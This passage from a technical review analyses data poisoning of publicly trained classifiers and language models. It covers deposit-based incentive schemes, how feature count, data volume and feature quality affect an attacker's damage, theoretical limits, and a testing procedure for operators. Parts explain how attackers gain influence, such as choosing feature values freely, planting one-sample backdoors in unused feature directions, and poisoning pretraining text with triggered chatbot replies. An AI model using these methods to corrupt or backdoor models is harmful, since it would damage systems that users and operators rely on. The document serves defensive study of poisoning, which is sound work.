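Harris thinks the models probably held up on IMDB because the data had so many features, and the next section examines how feature count changes an attacker's influence. The table suggests that the perceptron also stayed steady there partly because film reviews are harder to classify than running and cycling. A perceptron that gets only about 80% of reviews right receives more corrections from honest data, whatever its number of features. The two datasets differ in both feature count and difficulty, so Harris's runs cannot show how much each contributes.

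### The 2022 run

Ben Chaabene, Amayed and Cheriet (2022) report a better result in *Leveraging Centric Data Federated Learning Using Blockchain For Integrity Assurance*. They built a marketplace for models and training data, similar to Harris and Waggoner's system. It stores large datasets on a file-sharing network and only their hashes on the blockchain. With one honest agent and one malicious agent contributing, the accuracy of their IMDB model rose from 78% to 82.9%, while the malicious agent's balance fell almost to zero. A second model, which classifies pictures by whether they show a hot dog, improved from 59% to 63%.

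The description of the IMDB run is somewhat inconsistent. The model first trained on 20,000 of 25,000 reviews, but the dataset reportedly grew from 25,000 to 25,500 reviews in six days. If the agents' 500 reviews were the only new training data, then 2.5% more data raised accuracy by 4.9 points, which would be surprising. If the model also trained on the 5,000 reviews left out at the start, these may account for much of the gain. The paper's abstract describes a simulation with one user and about 100 new examples a day, but the results section describes two contributors and 83 examples a day.

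The incentive scheme also differs from Harris's because a contributor who finds a wrong label can correct it and collect a reward, as the honest agent in the simulation did. The poisoned samples may therefore have been in the dataset only briefly. If so, the run tested how well an agent that recognises wrong labels can correct them, and it provides little evidence of how poisoned samples affect a model when they remain in the dataset.

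Ben Chaabene and colleagues do not report the agents' deposits and intervals, the number of wrong labels, or a run without the malicious agent, in which accuracy might have risen further. They also write that, because they ran the experiment locally, they did not consider how malicious nodes affect data quality. "Nodes" may mean the computers that run the blockchain rather than the people who submit data, but either way the 4.9-point rise is weak evidence that the deposits protected the model.

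### Conditions that favoured the honest side

Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2020 one reports a run without deposits. With six correct labels for every wrong one, naive Bayes or nearest centroid might have stayed accurate anyway. The balances show that the rules moved money from the malicious agent to the honest one, but not that this protected the model, except perhaps by bankrupting the attacker.

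Representing all honest contributors by a single agent hides some of their losses. Suppose 1,000 people each submit one review, 200 of them lose a $5 deposit, and a few regular contributors collect $1,500 from attackers. A simulation with one honest agent would record a $500 profit, even though the 200 people who lost their deposits are unlikely to come back. A single honest agent also receives nearly all the refunds, so an attacker who reports an honest deposit gets only a very small share of it.

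The honest agent checks test accuracy, which requires a trustworthy test set that contributors can consult. Harris suggests that users keep their own hidden test sets, or that some organisation publishes ratings based on one. Many casual contributors would neither keep a test set nor consult ratings. This could change the results in either direction, because an agent that holds back when accuracy is low saves its deposits but also withholds corrections when they would help the model most.

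The malicious agent took ordinary examples, flipped their labels, and paid up to 100 units to submit them. It did not look for samples that would do more damage or cost less. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) studies attackers in a different setting, public leaderboards that rank competitors by their wins and losses. It compares an attacker who can only insert forged wins with one who sees the honest results and chooses which losses to turn into wins. It concludes that attackers are dangerous when they act on the values they see, and that a safety margin which covers only insertions is too small for an attacker who can choose. Someone poisoning a public model can see its weights and all the data submitted so far, so a simulation with blindly flipped labels probably understates the harm a given number of samples can do.

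All of this harm was to overall accuracy. Harris's agent did not try to promote a particular film or plant a trigger, so his results don't apply to targeted attacks or backdoors.

### A richer attacker

Both agents in Harris's simulations began with 10,000 units. He proposed varying these starting balances to find out how much honest contributors must spend to stop a much richer attacker, but nobody appears to have published that experiment. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024), which studies bribes to the people who run a blockchain, makes the general point that a system shown to be safe against a low-budget attacker is safe only against less wealthy attackers.

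A fair test of a rich attacker has to give it a larger balance and also let it submit more often, paying the higher deposits that frequent updates bring. At 50 units per wrong label, 10,000 units buy 200 poisoned samples and 160,000 buy about 3,200. By then the agent is using every hourly turn, so extra money makes no difference.

Some later simulations vary the amount of money at stake but don't measure how much damage an attacker can do for a given amount. *Self-Supervised Inference of Agents in Trustless Environments* (2024) describes a network in which AI agents compete for a reward of 20 tokens and one attacker may control many of them. The simulation varied the deposit from 0 to 2 tokens and the size of the network from 10 to 500 members. A deposit of 1% of the reward was enough to make the attack unprofitable. That would deter someone who wants the reward, but it might not deter a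 competitor who expects to lose money in order to ruin a film classifier.

In *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (2025), each participant starts with a stake of 100, and the share of malicious participants is an adjustable setting, listed as 15%. Participants submit updates to a shared model instead of single examples, and the malicious ones can switch between kinds of bad contribution during the run. This switching makes them harder to recognise than Harris's agent, which behaved the same way for months.

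### A procedure for testing a new system

An operator testing a planned system should start with one base case and change one quantity at a time. The example below uses the film-review classifier, with 9,500 honest reviews and an attacker who spends $500 at $1 per poisoned sample.

| What changes | Budget (B) | Cost per poisoned sample (c) | Poison count (k) | Clean count (n) | Features (d) | Poison share (ε) |
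|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base case) | $500 | $1 | 500 | 9,500 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Price | $500 | $0.50 or $2 | 1,000 or 250 | 9,500 | 1,000 | 9.5% or 2.6% |
| Budget | $250 or $1,000 | $1 | 250 or 1,000 | 9,500 | 1,000 | 2.6% or 9.5% |
| Honest data, same poison count | $500 | $1 | 500 | 4,750 or 19,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% or 2.6% |
| Honest data, same poison share | $250 or $1,000 | $1 | 250 or 1,000 | 4,750 or 19,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
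| Features | $500 | $1 | 500 | 9,500 | 100 or 10,000 | 5% |

An attacker can buy 1,000 poisoned samples if the price is halved or the budget is doubled, but the two changes may not have the same effect, because honest contributors also pay the price and a lower one might attract more of them. The simulation should therefore include people who decide whether to contribute based on the cost. In a deposit scheme, the operator sets the fee and deposit directly, and the cost per poisoned sample then changes with the model's accuracy. The figures in the table are starting values, and the program should record how many poisoned samples the attacker could actually afford.

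Two series of runs with increasing amounts of honest data can show whether damage depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset. One series keeps the number constant, and the other keeps the share constant. If damage stays the same throughout a series, this suggests that it depends on the quantity held constant. In the constant-share series, the attacker needs a larger budget as the amount of honest data grows, so the results describe what a richer attacker can do.

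The operator should also compare each run that includes an attacker with a clean run that has the same number of features, because the number of features affects accuracy even when all the data is honest. The IMDB perceptron scores about 62% with 100 words and 79% with 1,000, so a poisoned model with 1,000 features could easily be more accurate than a clean one with 100. A further run with the attacker present and the deposits switched off would show how much the deposits achieve.

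*Incentive Alignment for Electricity Data Assets in China* (2026) separates the effects of its rules by simulating 100 agents and comparing a baseline, a version that only records actions on a blockchain, one that adds a single kind of penalty, and the complete scheme. By design, the agents behave the same in the first two, because a record with no consequences gives them no reason to change.

The attacker should adapt, at a minimum by looking at the current model before choosing what to submit, waiting when deposits are high, and collecting refunds early if these help it later. *AME* (2026), which studies payments to people whose work goes into generative AI, offers a simple way to model learning. Each of its 100 agents keeps running scores of how well honesty and cheating have paid, and uses them to decide what to do over 500 rounds. With no checks, honesty fell to 1.2%. Auditing everything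 raised it to 98.8%, while a scheme that combined penalties and reputation reached 95.7% at a tenth of the auditing cost. These agents cheat for money, whereas a poisoner wants to do damage, so its score should measure damage per dollar spent.

The operator should repeat every setting with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of the reviews and the timing of the agents. If the final accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point across seeds, a single run could easily show or hide a one-point drop by chance, while the average of ten runs has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 points either way. Giving each poisoned run the same seed as its clean partner removes some of this variation, because both receive the honest reviews in the same order.

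The results should include the final accuracy, the lowest accuracy and the time spent below an acceptable level, since the final figure alone would not have shown the activity perceptron's earlier period of low accuracy. Targeted errors and backdoors need separate runs in which the operator chooses the target or trigger and so can measure the attack success rate.

For honest contributors, the operator should simulate many separate accounts and report how many lose money and how much those accounts typically lose. The program must keep running after the last submission until it has settled every deposit, as the electricity simulation does. With Harris's rules, that takes at least nine more days, and stopping sooner would leave out the money transferred at the final deadline.

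## How the number of features changes an attacker's influence

Harris suggested that his film-review models probably kept their accuracy "because there are so many features". They used 1,000 words as features, while the fitness data, on which the perceptron repeatedly collapsed, had nine values per example. A model that relies on many words should suffer less when an attacker spoils a few of them, but each extra feature also gives the attacker another value to set. For a nearest centroid classifier, a short calculation shows which effect is larger.

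### How far poison can move an average

Suppose every feature lies between 0 and 1, and poisoned samples make up a share ε of the examples labelled "positive". The centroid of that class, which is the average of its examples, is then

(1 − ε) × honest average + ε × average of the poisoned samples

so it has moved by ε times the distance between the poisoned samples and the honest average. On each feature that distance is at most 1. Over d features it is at most √d, by Pythagoras's theorem, which gives

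largest shift = ε√d

An attacker can get close to this limit when the honest averages are near 0 or 1. Word features have averages near 0 because most words are missing from most reviews. If the honest averages were all 0.5, the largest shift would be half as big.

Suppose the honest averages of the two classes are one unit apart. A typical positive review lies at the honest positive average. Once poison has moved the positive centroid by one unit, that review is equally far from both centroids, and the classifier can no longer classify it. This happens when ε√d = 1, or ε = 1/√d. The last column of the table applies this to the 9,500 honest reviews in the earlier base case, assuming half are positive.

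| Features | Poison share of the class at which the shift equals the distance | Poisoned samples against 4,750 honest ones |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 33% | 2,375 |
| 100 | 10% | 528 |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 155 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 48 |

On these assumptions, a model with more features is easier to ruin, which is the reverse of Harris's explanation. The figures are only an illustration, because they assume that the classes stay one unit apart as the number of features grows from nine to 1,000. This means the 991 added features don't help to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

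If every added feature is informative, the disadvantage disappears. Suppose the two class averages differ by a third on every feature. The distance between them is then √d / 3, which is 1 for 9 features and about 10.5 for 1,000. The distance the attacker can move the average grows in proportion to this, so the share is 33% for any number of features.

Real data falls somewhere in between. If m of the d features differ by a third and the others not at all, the share is

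ε = ⅓ × √(m / d)

With 1,000 features, this gives 3.2% if nine are informative, 10% if 90 are, and 17% if 250 are. A gap of a third is also a generous assumption for a single word, since the word would have to appear in, say, 50% of positive reviews and 17% of negative ones.

In each of Harris's review samples, only 20 of the 1,000 features were 1 and the rest were 0, which also limits the attacker. If the system enforces this pattern, and honest reviews vary enough in their words to keep each feature's average near 0, a poisoned sample can lie only about √20, or 4.5 units, from the honest average. The largest shift becomes ε√20, and the share rises from 3.2% to about 22%, still below the 33% for nine unrestricted features. The short inputs, rather than the long vocabulary, would therefore explain some robustness.

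The same cap limits how far one sample can move a perceptron's weights, because each weight changes in proportion to its feature's value. A sample with 1,000 active words can move the weights about seven times as far as one with 20.

### Sturdier kinds of average

The calculation depends on limiting values to between 0 and 1. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that without a limit, a single outlier can move an ordinary mean by any amount. One value of 1,000,000 among 9,999 values near zero moves the average by about 100.

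A median is the usual remedy. For a single feature with a bell-shaped distribution, poisoned samples move the median by an amount proportional to ε, however extreme their values are. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each feature separately, but an error of order ε on each of d features gives a total error of order ε√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the samples, can have an error of the same order if the poisoned samples all lie on the same side. The coordinate-wise median is unsuitable for word features, because any word that appears in fewer than half of the reviews in both classes has a median of 0 in both and so can't help distinguish them.

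Deleting points far from the average does not fully protect the mean, because honest points are also far from the average when there are many features. If each feature varies independently around its mean with a standard deviation of 1, a typical honest example lies about √d from the average, where d is the number of features. That distance is 3 with nine features and about 32 with 1,000. Poisoned samples at that distance look ordinary individually, but if they make up a fraction ε of the data and all lie in the same direction, they move the mean by about ε√d.

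Better estimators look for this common direction. To move the mean by δ, a fraction ε of the samples must lie an average of δ/ε away, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. For example, if 3% of the samples move the mean by half a unit, they lie nearly 17 units away on average and raise the variance from 1 to about 9. The estimator finds the direction with the largest variance, removes or down-weights the most extreme points along it, including some honest ones, and repeats until no direction has unusually large variance.

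According to Diakonikolas and Kane, two research groups found the first efficient methods of this kind. One group's paper, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016), gives methods whose error depends on ε but not on d. The error is of order ε√log(1/ε) for data with tails like a bell curve's and a known spread, and of order √ε when the operator knows only that the variance is bounded.

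These guarantees still require more honest data when there are more features. For bell-shaped data, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to d/ε², where d is the number of features, so going from 9 features to 1,000 multiplies it by about 111. The method also needs all the submissions at once, so it does not suit a contract that trains on each one as it arrives.

### Two image datasets held and the film reviews did not

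In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) tested much larger vocabularies than Harris later used. They trained support vector machines, which are linear models that leave the widest possible margin between the classes. The attacker knew the training data and the defence, and could add examples but not alter existing ones.

Before training, a filter removed every example that was too far from the centroid of its class. The filter used the true centroids, which no real operator would know, so the test favored the defender.

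| Dataset | Honest examples | Features | Test error without poison | Test error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 23%, with 3% poison |
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 13,007 | 784 | 1% | At most 4%, with up to 30% poison |
| Dogfish (pictures of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% | At most 4%, with up to 30% poison |

(The poison percentages are relative to the honest data. As shares of all the data, 3% is 2.9% and 30% is 23%.)

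Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the IMDB result to the dataset's many features, many of them irrelevant. The irrelevant features gave poisoned samples more room to vary without being filtered out, but didn't move the two classes further apart. The same happens in the centroid calculation when the added features are useless.

The number of features alone does not predict the results, however. Dogfish had more features than images, yet the model trained on it stayed accurate. Its features came from a neural network that had already learned to recognise objects, so many of them probably helped to tell a dog from a fish. Most of the 89,527 words in the reviews are unlikely to help much in predicting whether the reviewer enjoyed the film.

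The image datasets' resistance to attack also depended on a filter that the attacker could not influence. When the filter estimated the centroids from the poisoned data, as a real filter might, 30% poison raised the error to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish. Both datasets still resisted attack at 5% poison or less.

### Why Harris's film-review models stayed accurate

Harris used different models from the Stanford test and a vocabulary about a ninetieth of the size, and his attacker may have run out of money. It probably matters more that his attacker only reversed labels, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues chose the words and the label together to do as much damage as possible. When they tried reversing labels on the same IMDB data, the attack failed.

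The centroid calculation explains the gap. Negative reviews labelled "positive" lie, on average, at the negative centroid. They therefore move the positive average by

ε × distance between the classes

and the number of features does not appear. With classes one unit apart and 3% poison, the shift is 0.03 units. Samples chosen freely from 1,000 features could move the same average by up to 0.95 units.

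If the attacker reverses the same share of labels in both classes, the two class averages move toward each other by equal amounts. The boundary halfway between them stays where it was until half the labels are wrong, so the classifier gives the same answers as before, apart from chance variation. We would therefore expect Harris's nearest centroid models to stay accurate with 9 features as well as with 1,000, and they did. His simulation doesn't test whether extra features protect a model, because his attacker never used them.

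An attacker who can only change labels can still do better than Harris's attacker. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, a 2025 paper, compares random flips with flips chosen for their effect on a logistic regression model. On image benchmarks, the chosen flips lowered accuracy substantially more for the same budget. They also remained effective when the system combined updates with a coordinate-wise median.

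*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) gives some support to Harris's view in this narrower setting. It concludes that an attacker must flip more labels to change a model by a given amount when there are more features, and fewer when samples far outnumber features. A large number of features may therefore help against someone who can only relabel fixed examples, such as a paid annotator. It may not help against someone who can submit a whole review, because they can also choose its words.

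### Separation, spread and permitted range

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for properties that explain why some datasets resist attacks meant to lower accuracy. They ran the strongest attacks then known against undefended linear models and recorded the worst result for each dataset.

They then projected the data onto the clean model's weights, which gives each example a single score, and measured three quantities. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. Spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. The permitted range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that any allowed input could get.

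| Dataset | Error without poison | Increase with 3% poison, in points | Separation / spread | Separation / permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam and ordinary email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
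| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

(The figures are for support vector machines. The two ratios leave out examples that the clean model already misclassifies.)

The three MNIST rows use images of the same size, so they have the same number of features. Poisoning still did more than twice as much damage to the model that separates 4s from 9s, which look alike, as to the one that separates 1s from 7s. Low error on clean data did not predict less damage either. The filtered Enron model made almost no errors before the attack and was damaged most by it, while the Adult model was wrong about a fifth of the time and barely got worse.

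Suya and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the damage, with ε measured relative to the honest data:

error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + ε × loss at the full permitted range

The loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise, and it grows as an example's score moves further to the wrong side of the boundary. The number of features matters only through the two terms on the right. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, the permitted range is the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. A thousand useless words that by chance have weights of 0.01 or −0.01 would therefore widen the range by 10. If at most 20 words can be active, only the 20 largest positive weights and the 20 most negative ones affect the range.

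Two further experiments changed these properties. Filtering the Enron data raised the ratio of separation to permitted range from 0.01 to 0.11, but poison still raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filter. Better features had a clearer effect. Suya and colleagues trained linear models to tell trucks from ships, using features from increasingly capable image networks. As the features improved, the damage fell, and its correlation with each of the two ratios was −0.98.

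This is good evidence that feature quality matters for linear models, although most of it is correlational. The attacks were the best known at the time, but a better one might succeed on a dataset that resisted them.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

If useless features help an attacker, removing them should reduce the damage. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) tested this in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, using a dataset with 16 classes, more than 11,000 samples and more than 260 features. They flipped 5% or 15% of the training labels, choosing examples near the model's decision boundary, and compared the loss of accuracy with and without feature reduction.

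For support vector machines, all four feature-reduction methods reduced the accuracy lost to the attack. Two methods that rank features by how much they help predict the label did best. The methods helped decision trees little, and the results for random forests were inconsistent. A smaller loss does not guarantee higher accuracy under attack, since removing features can make the model trained on clean data less accurate. The attack changed only labels, so the experiment does not cover an attacker who fills useless features with chosen values.

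*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned sample can be enough to plant a backdoor in a linear model. If the honest data leaves some direction among the features unused, an attacker can put the backdoor there without changing the model's answers on honest inputs. For example, a vocabulary has such directions if it includes words that no honest contributor uses.

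The proof allows the poisoned input to be far larger than any honest one, so a strict limit on input size would remove the guarantee but might not stop the attack. On real datasets, Peinemann and colleagues achieved a 100% attack success rate with much smaller inputs than the proof requires, though they did not test whether a filter would have caught these inputs.

None of these results supports a single safe number of features. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), the effect of poisoned data depends on the ratio of features to samples, so 1,000 features could be harmless in one dataset but harmful in another.

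### What to check before opening a model to the public

An operator can start by comparing each feature's average value in the two classes. Features whose averages hardly differ are candidates for removal, although some may be useful in combination with others. The comparison should use only data from before public collection began, because an attacker could use public submissions to influence which features are kept.

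Cutting the IMDB perceptron's features from 1,000 words to 100 lowers its accuracy by about 17 points, and few operators would accept that loss to protect against an attack that may never happen. Words that never occur in the trusted data are easier to drop because they don't improve accuracy yet, but the model then cannot learn new slang until the operator adds it to the vocabulary.

The system should also reject any value outside the permitted range. If a program that expects values from 0 to 1 accepts a 10, the largest possible shift is about ten times as big, and the 3.2% share for 1,000 features falls to about 0.3%. Word counts are risky because a review can repeat "wonderful" 500 times. Recording only whether a word occurs avoids this. For measurements such as heart rate, the operator can use trusted examples to fix the limits before collection opens.

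A cap on active features needs similar enforcement, because nothing else stops an attacker from submitting a review that contains all 1,000 words. In the one-unit illustration, the critical share is 22% with a cap of 20 words, 11% with 80 and 5.6% with 320. A low cap discards part of every long review, so the operator should check how many of the model's words honest reviews contain before choosing one. Alternatively, scaling each input to the same total length lets long reviews in but gives each of their words less influence.

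When the operator simulates attacks on models with different numbers of features, the simulated attacker has to choose the words as well as the label. If the attacker only flips labels, a large vocabulary could look as safe as a small one.

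## Does more training data protect overall accuracy?

An operator who cannot change the features can still collect more honest data. The centroid shifts in the previous section all grew with the poison share ε, and adding honest samples lowers that share. More data therefore helps against an attack that lowers accuracy, as long as the honest samples increase faster than the poisoned ones.

### One attacker or a growing crowd

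In the base case, 500 of the 10,000 reviews are poisoned, a 5% share. If they all come from a single competitor who has spent the whole budget, adding honest reviews until the total reaches a million cuts that share to 0.05%. But if one review in 20 comes from a malicious contributor however many people take part, a million reviews include 50,000 poisoned ones, and the share stays at 5%.

Real systems can fall between these cases. If the number of poisoned samples grows in proportion to the square root of the number of honest samples, a hundredfold increase in honest data comes with a tenfold increase in poisoned samples, and the poisoned share falls to about a tenth of its previous value. A popular model may also attract attackers who would have ignored a small one.

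Lowering the submission cost to attract more contributors may not reduce the share of malicious data. If halving the cost doubles both the amount of honest data and k, the number of malicious submissions, that share stays the same.

### Sampling error and poisoning bias

An average shows what extra data can and cannot fix. Suppose honest values vary around their true mean with a standard deviation of σ. The average of n of them typically misses the true mean by

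sampling error = σ / √n

Now suppose an attacker adds values that all lie a distance R from the honest mean, on the same side. They make up a share ε of the data, so they move the average by

poisoning bias = εR

The clean count n does not appear in the second formula. More honest data reduces the bias only by reducing ε. The two errors are equal when

n = (σ / εR)²

If σ and R are both 1 and the poisoned share is 1%, this happens at n = 10,000. The table compares an attacker who submits 100 poisoned samples with a crowd whose submissions are always 1% poisoned. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors.

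| Honest samples | Sampling error | Bias, 100 poisoned samples | Total error | Bias, 1% poison | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0010 | 0.0033 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Increasing the number of honest samples from 10,000 to a million cuts the total error by 93% if the attacker is limited to 100 samples. If the attacker's share stays at 1%, the same increase cuts the error by 29%, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the growth from 10,000 to 100,000.

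The point at which extra data stops helping depends on how far a poisoned value can lie from the honest ones. Take a word that appears in 10% of honest reviews. Its feature has a standard deviation of 0.3, and a poisoned review that contains the word lies 0.9 from the honest average. At a 1% share, the bias equals the sampling error with only about 1,100 honest reviews. (With d such features, both errors grow by a factor of √d, so the number stays the same.)

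Ordinary error bars don't include the error from poisoned data, because they measure only sampling error. With a million honest samples and 1% poison, the standard error is 0.001, but the average is wrong by 0.01, ten times as much. Collecting more data with the same share of poison narrows the error bars without correcting the average, so the operator becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

### A limit that no amount of data removes

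A cleverer method than averaging might do better, but Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that every method faces a limit. In their setting, each training example has a fixed chance of coming from an attacker, who chooses both the input and the label. No method can guarantee an error rate of ε′ once the malicious share reaches

ε′ / (1 + ε′)

For example, suppose 5% of honest film reviews use the word "sick", always as praise, and nothing else in those reviews reveals their verdict. Among 10,000 honest reviews, 500 contain "sick" and have the label "positive". The attacker adds 500 more reviews that contain "sick" and labels them "negative".

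If honest reviewers instead used "sick" only as an insult, the honest data would contain 500 negative examples, and the attacker could add 500 positive ones. The training set would be the same in both cases, so no method could determine which meaning was right. Whichever meaning it used, it would misclassify 5% of honest reviews in one of the two cases. The attacker contributes 500 of the 10,500 examples, or 4.76% (0.05 / 1.05).

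With a hundred times as much data and the same malicious share, the method would receive 50,000 positive and 50,000 negative examples and would still have to guess. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, a 1999 paper, notes that the limit holds at any sample size for any nontrivial class of models.

In terms of counts, the limit is simpler. The lowest error rate that any method can guarantee is at least

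ε / (1 − ε) = k / n

With 500 poisoned reviews and 9,500 honest ones, the ratio of poisoned to honest reviews is 5.3%. If the number of honest reviews rises to 95,000 and the number of poisoned ones stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.53%. It doesn't fall if the number of poisoned reviews grows in proportion to the number of honest ones.

More data does help when the malicious share is below the limit. The 1999 paper proves that the number of examples needed is at least of the order of

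ε′ / Δ² + v / Δ

where Δ is the gap between the malicious share and the limit, and v measures the flexibility of the class of models. For a linear classifier with d features, v is d + 1. Suppose the classifier has 1,000 features and the target error is 5%, so the limit is 4.76%. A malicious share of 3.76% gives a requirement of the order of 100,000 examples, and a share of 4.66% raises it to about a million. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the roughly tenfold increase means much. An operator can therefore compensate for a higher share by collecting more data, but each step towards the limit costs more than the last.

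Random mistakes don't limit accuracy in this way. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that many efficient methods can reach any accuracy short of perfection if each label has the same independent chance of being wrong and that chance is below 50% by some fixed margin, but that with adversarial noise the error essentially cannot fall below the noise rate.

Kearns and Li's limit applies to what a method can guarantee in the worst case, so error on a particular dataset may be lower. When Steinhardt and colleagues used an ideal filter to protect a dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s, the error was at most 4%, while the limit would have allowed 30%. Those digits look different, so the attacker could not create the kind of tie that "sick" creates.

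### How quickly damage falls as poison becomes rarer

If the operator lowers the poison share ε, the benefit depends on how damage changes with ε. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, September 2026) first shows that a small amount of poison moves a smooth model's weights by a distance proportional to ε. The clean model was already at the point of lowest loss, where the loss curve is flat, so the loss increases in proportion to the square of that distance, and therefore to ε².

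For example, the average has a bias of εR, so its squared error rises by ε²R². Reducing the malicious share ε tenfold cuts this increase a hundredfold.

Halder and colleagues prove the ε² rule under three conditions. The loss must be smooth enough to have a power series, it must curve upwards in every direction from the clean optimum, and the clean test loss must have its minimum at that same point. Damage must then grow as a whole-number power of ε, normally 2. If measured damage grows as ε^1.3, for example, at least one condition has failed.

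They then constructed a model in which this happens. Each example has one active feature, and a few examples have extremely large values. The chance that a value exceeds t is

t to the power of −q

so if q is 2, one value in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. The training method cuts every large value down to a maximum, τ. A higher maximum preserves more of the information in rare honest examples, but it also gives poisoned samples more room, since the attacker's labels rise with τ. The best choice of τ increases as poison becomes rarer. That moving optimum breaks the smoothness condition and produces fractional powers.

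The exponent also depends on how the number of features compares with the number of samples. The table gives the exponent for each case and the factor by which damage falls when the share of poisoned data falls tenfold.

| q | Features grow in step with samples: q / (q + 2) | Samples greatly outnumber features: 2 − 2/q |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 (2.7 times) | 0.67 (4.6 times) |
| 2 | 0.50 (3.2 times) | 1.00 (10 times) |
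| 3 | 0.60 (4.0 times) | 1.33 (22 times) |
| 4 | 0.67 (4.6 times) | 1.50 (32 times) |

When there are far more samples than features, each feature receives many honest samples and many poisoned ones. The poisoned samples shift each feature's weight by a small amount proportional to ε, and the damage depends on the square of that shift. When the number of features grows in proportion to the number of samples, each feature has only a few honest samples, so a single poisoned one can change its weight substantially. Lowering ε then reduces the number of affected features, but not the damage to each one.

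A film-review classifier has both common and rare features. Thousands of honest reviews contain "wonderful", so one poisoned review barely changes that word's weight. A director's surname might appear in only three reviews, and a poisoned fourth could determine its weight. If the operator doubles both the data and the vocabulary, many words will remain as rare as that surname, so the extra data protects overall accuracy best if the vocabulary stays the same.

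The order in the table does not hold for q below about 1.24, where the exponent is higher when features grow in step with samples. The exponents also assume that the operator chooses the best τ for the actual poison share. A real operator would not know that share, and a badly chosen τ would lead to more damage.

### What happens in language models

Halder and colleagues began by training language models on web text with different shares of poison and comparing each one with a clean model of the same size and training length. They measured damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 20, the model is as uncertain about the next token (a word or word fragment) as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

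| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 8.7 billion | 66,090 |
| 388 million | 12.8 billion | 97,530 |
| 490 million | 13.9 billion | 106,364 |
| 774 million | 16.5 billion | 125,959 |
| 1.29 billion | 39.9 billion | 304,031 |

The poisoned text looked like a conversation with a chatbot. In one set of runs the chatbot's reply was random characters, and in another it was a French translation of an English document. The damage approximately followed a power law,

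damage ≈ C × ε to the power of a

in which a was not a whole number. Both a and C changed during training and with model size, so no single exponent describes these runs. In the smaller models, a starts near 1 early in training and then falls towards 0, according to Halder and colleagues. In the larger ones it starts near 1 and rises. An exponent near 0 would mean that diluting the poison hardly reduces the damage.

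At the end of the planned training, a and C were both higher for larger models. However, the largest model trained on 39.9 billion tokens, about twice what the formula for training length gives for its size. Some of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from longer training, which also changes the exponent.

In the theory's explanation for the fractional exponents, training time has the same role as the maximum τ. A model learns some patterns more slowly than others, and stopping training early leaves the slow ones unlearned, much as a low τ discards rare large values. Longer training recovers more of the honest signal but also gives the poison more influence.

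Halder and colleagues have proved the ε² rule and the exponents of their simplified model, and their simulations of that model match the predictions. Extending these results to language models is a hypothesis. It assumes that a simple quadratic curve describes the loss late in training, that learning times include many extremely long ones, and that the runs lasted about as long as the theory needs for a fractional exponent to appear.

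They tested the assumption about learning times on one model, with 168 million parameters and 3 billion training tokens. The slow patterns did seem to follow a power law, with an exponent of about 0.3. If we put that into their formula, with their neutral values for the unknown quantities, the damage exponent is

a = 2 − 2 / (2 + 0.3) ≈ 1.13

With an exponent of 1.13, a tenfold reduction in the share of poisoned data would cut the damage about 13-fold instead of a hundredfold. The exponent comes from the hypothesis and was not fitted to measured damage, so it is a poor basis for a safety margin.

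The damage may also have been low because every poisoned conversation contained the same unusual character ten times in a row. This could have helped the models learn to produce gibberish or French only after that marker. An attacker who wanted to damage the models' responses to ordinary text would leave the marker out.

### Logistic regression on eight datasets

A fixed share of carefully chosen poisoned data can do far more damage than Kearns and Li's limit requires. In November 2026, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt tested this on eight small datasets in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*. They trained on 30% of each dataset and tested on the rest, using five random splits.

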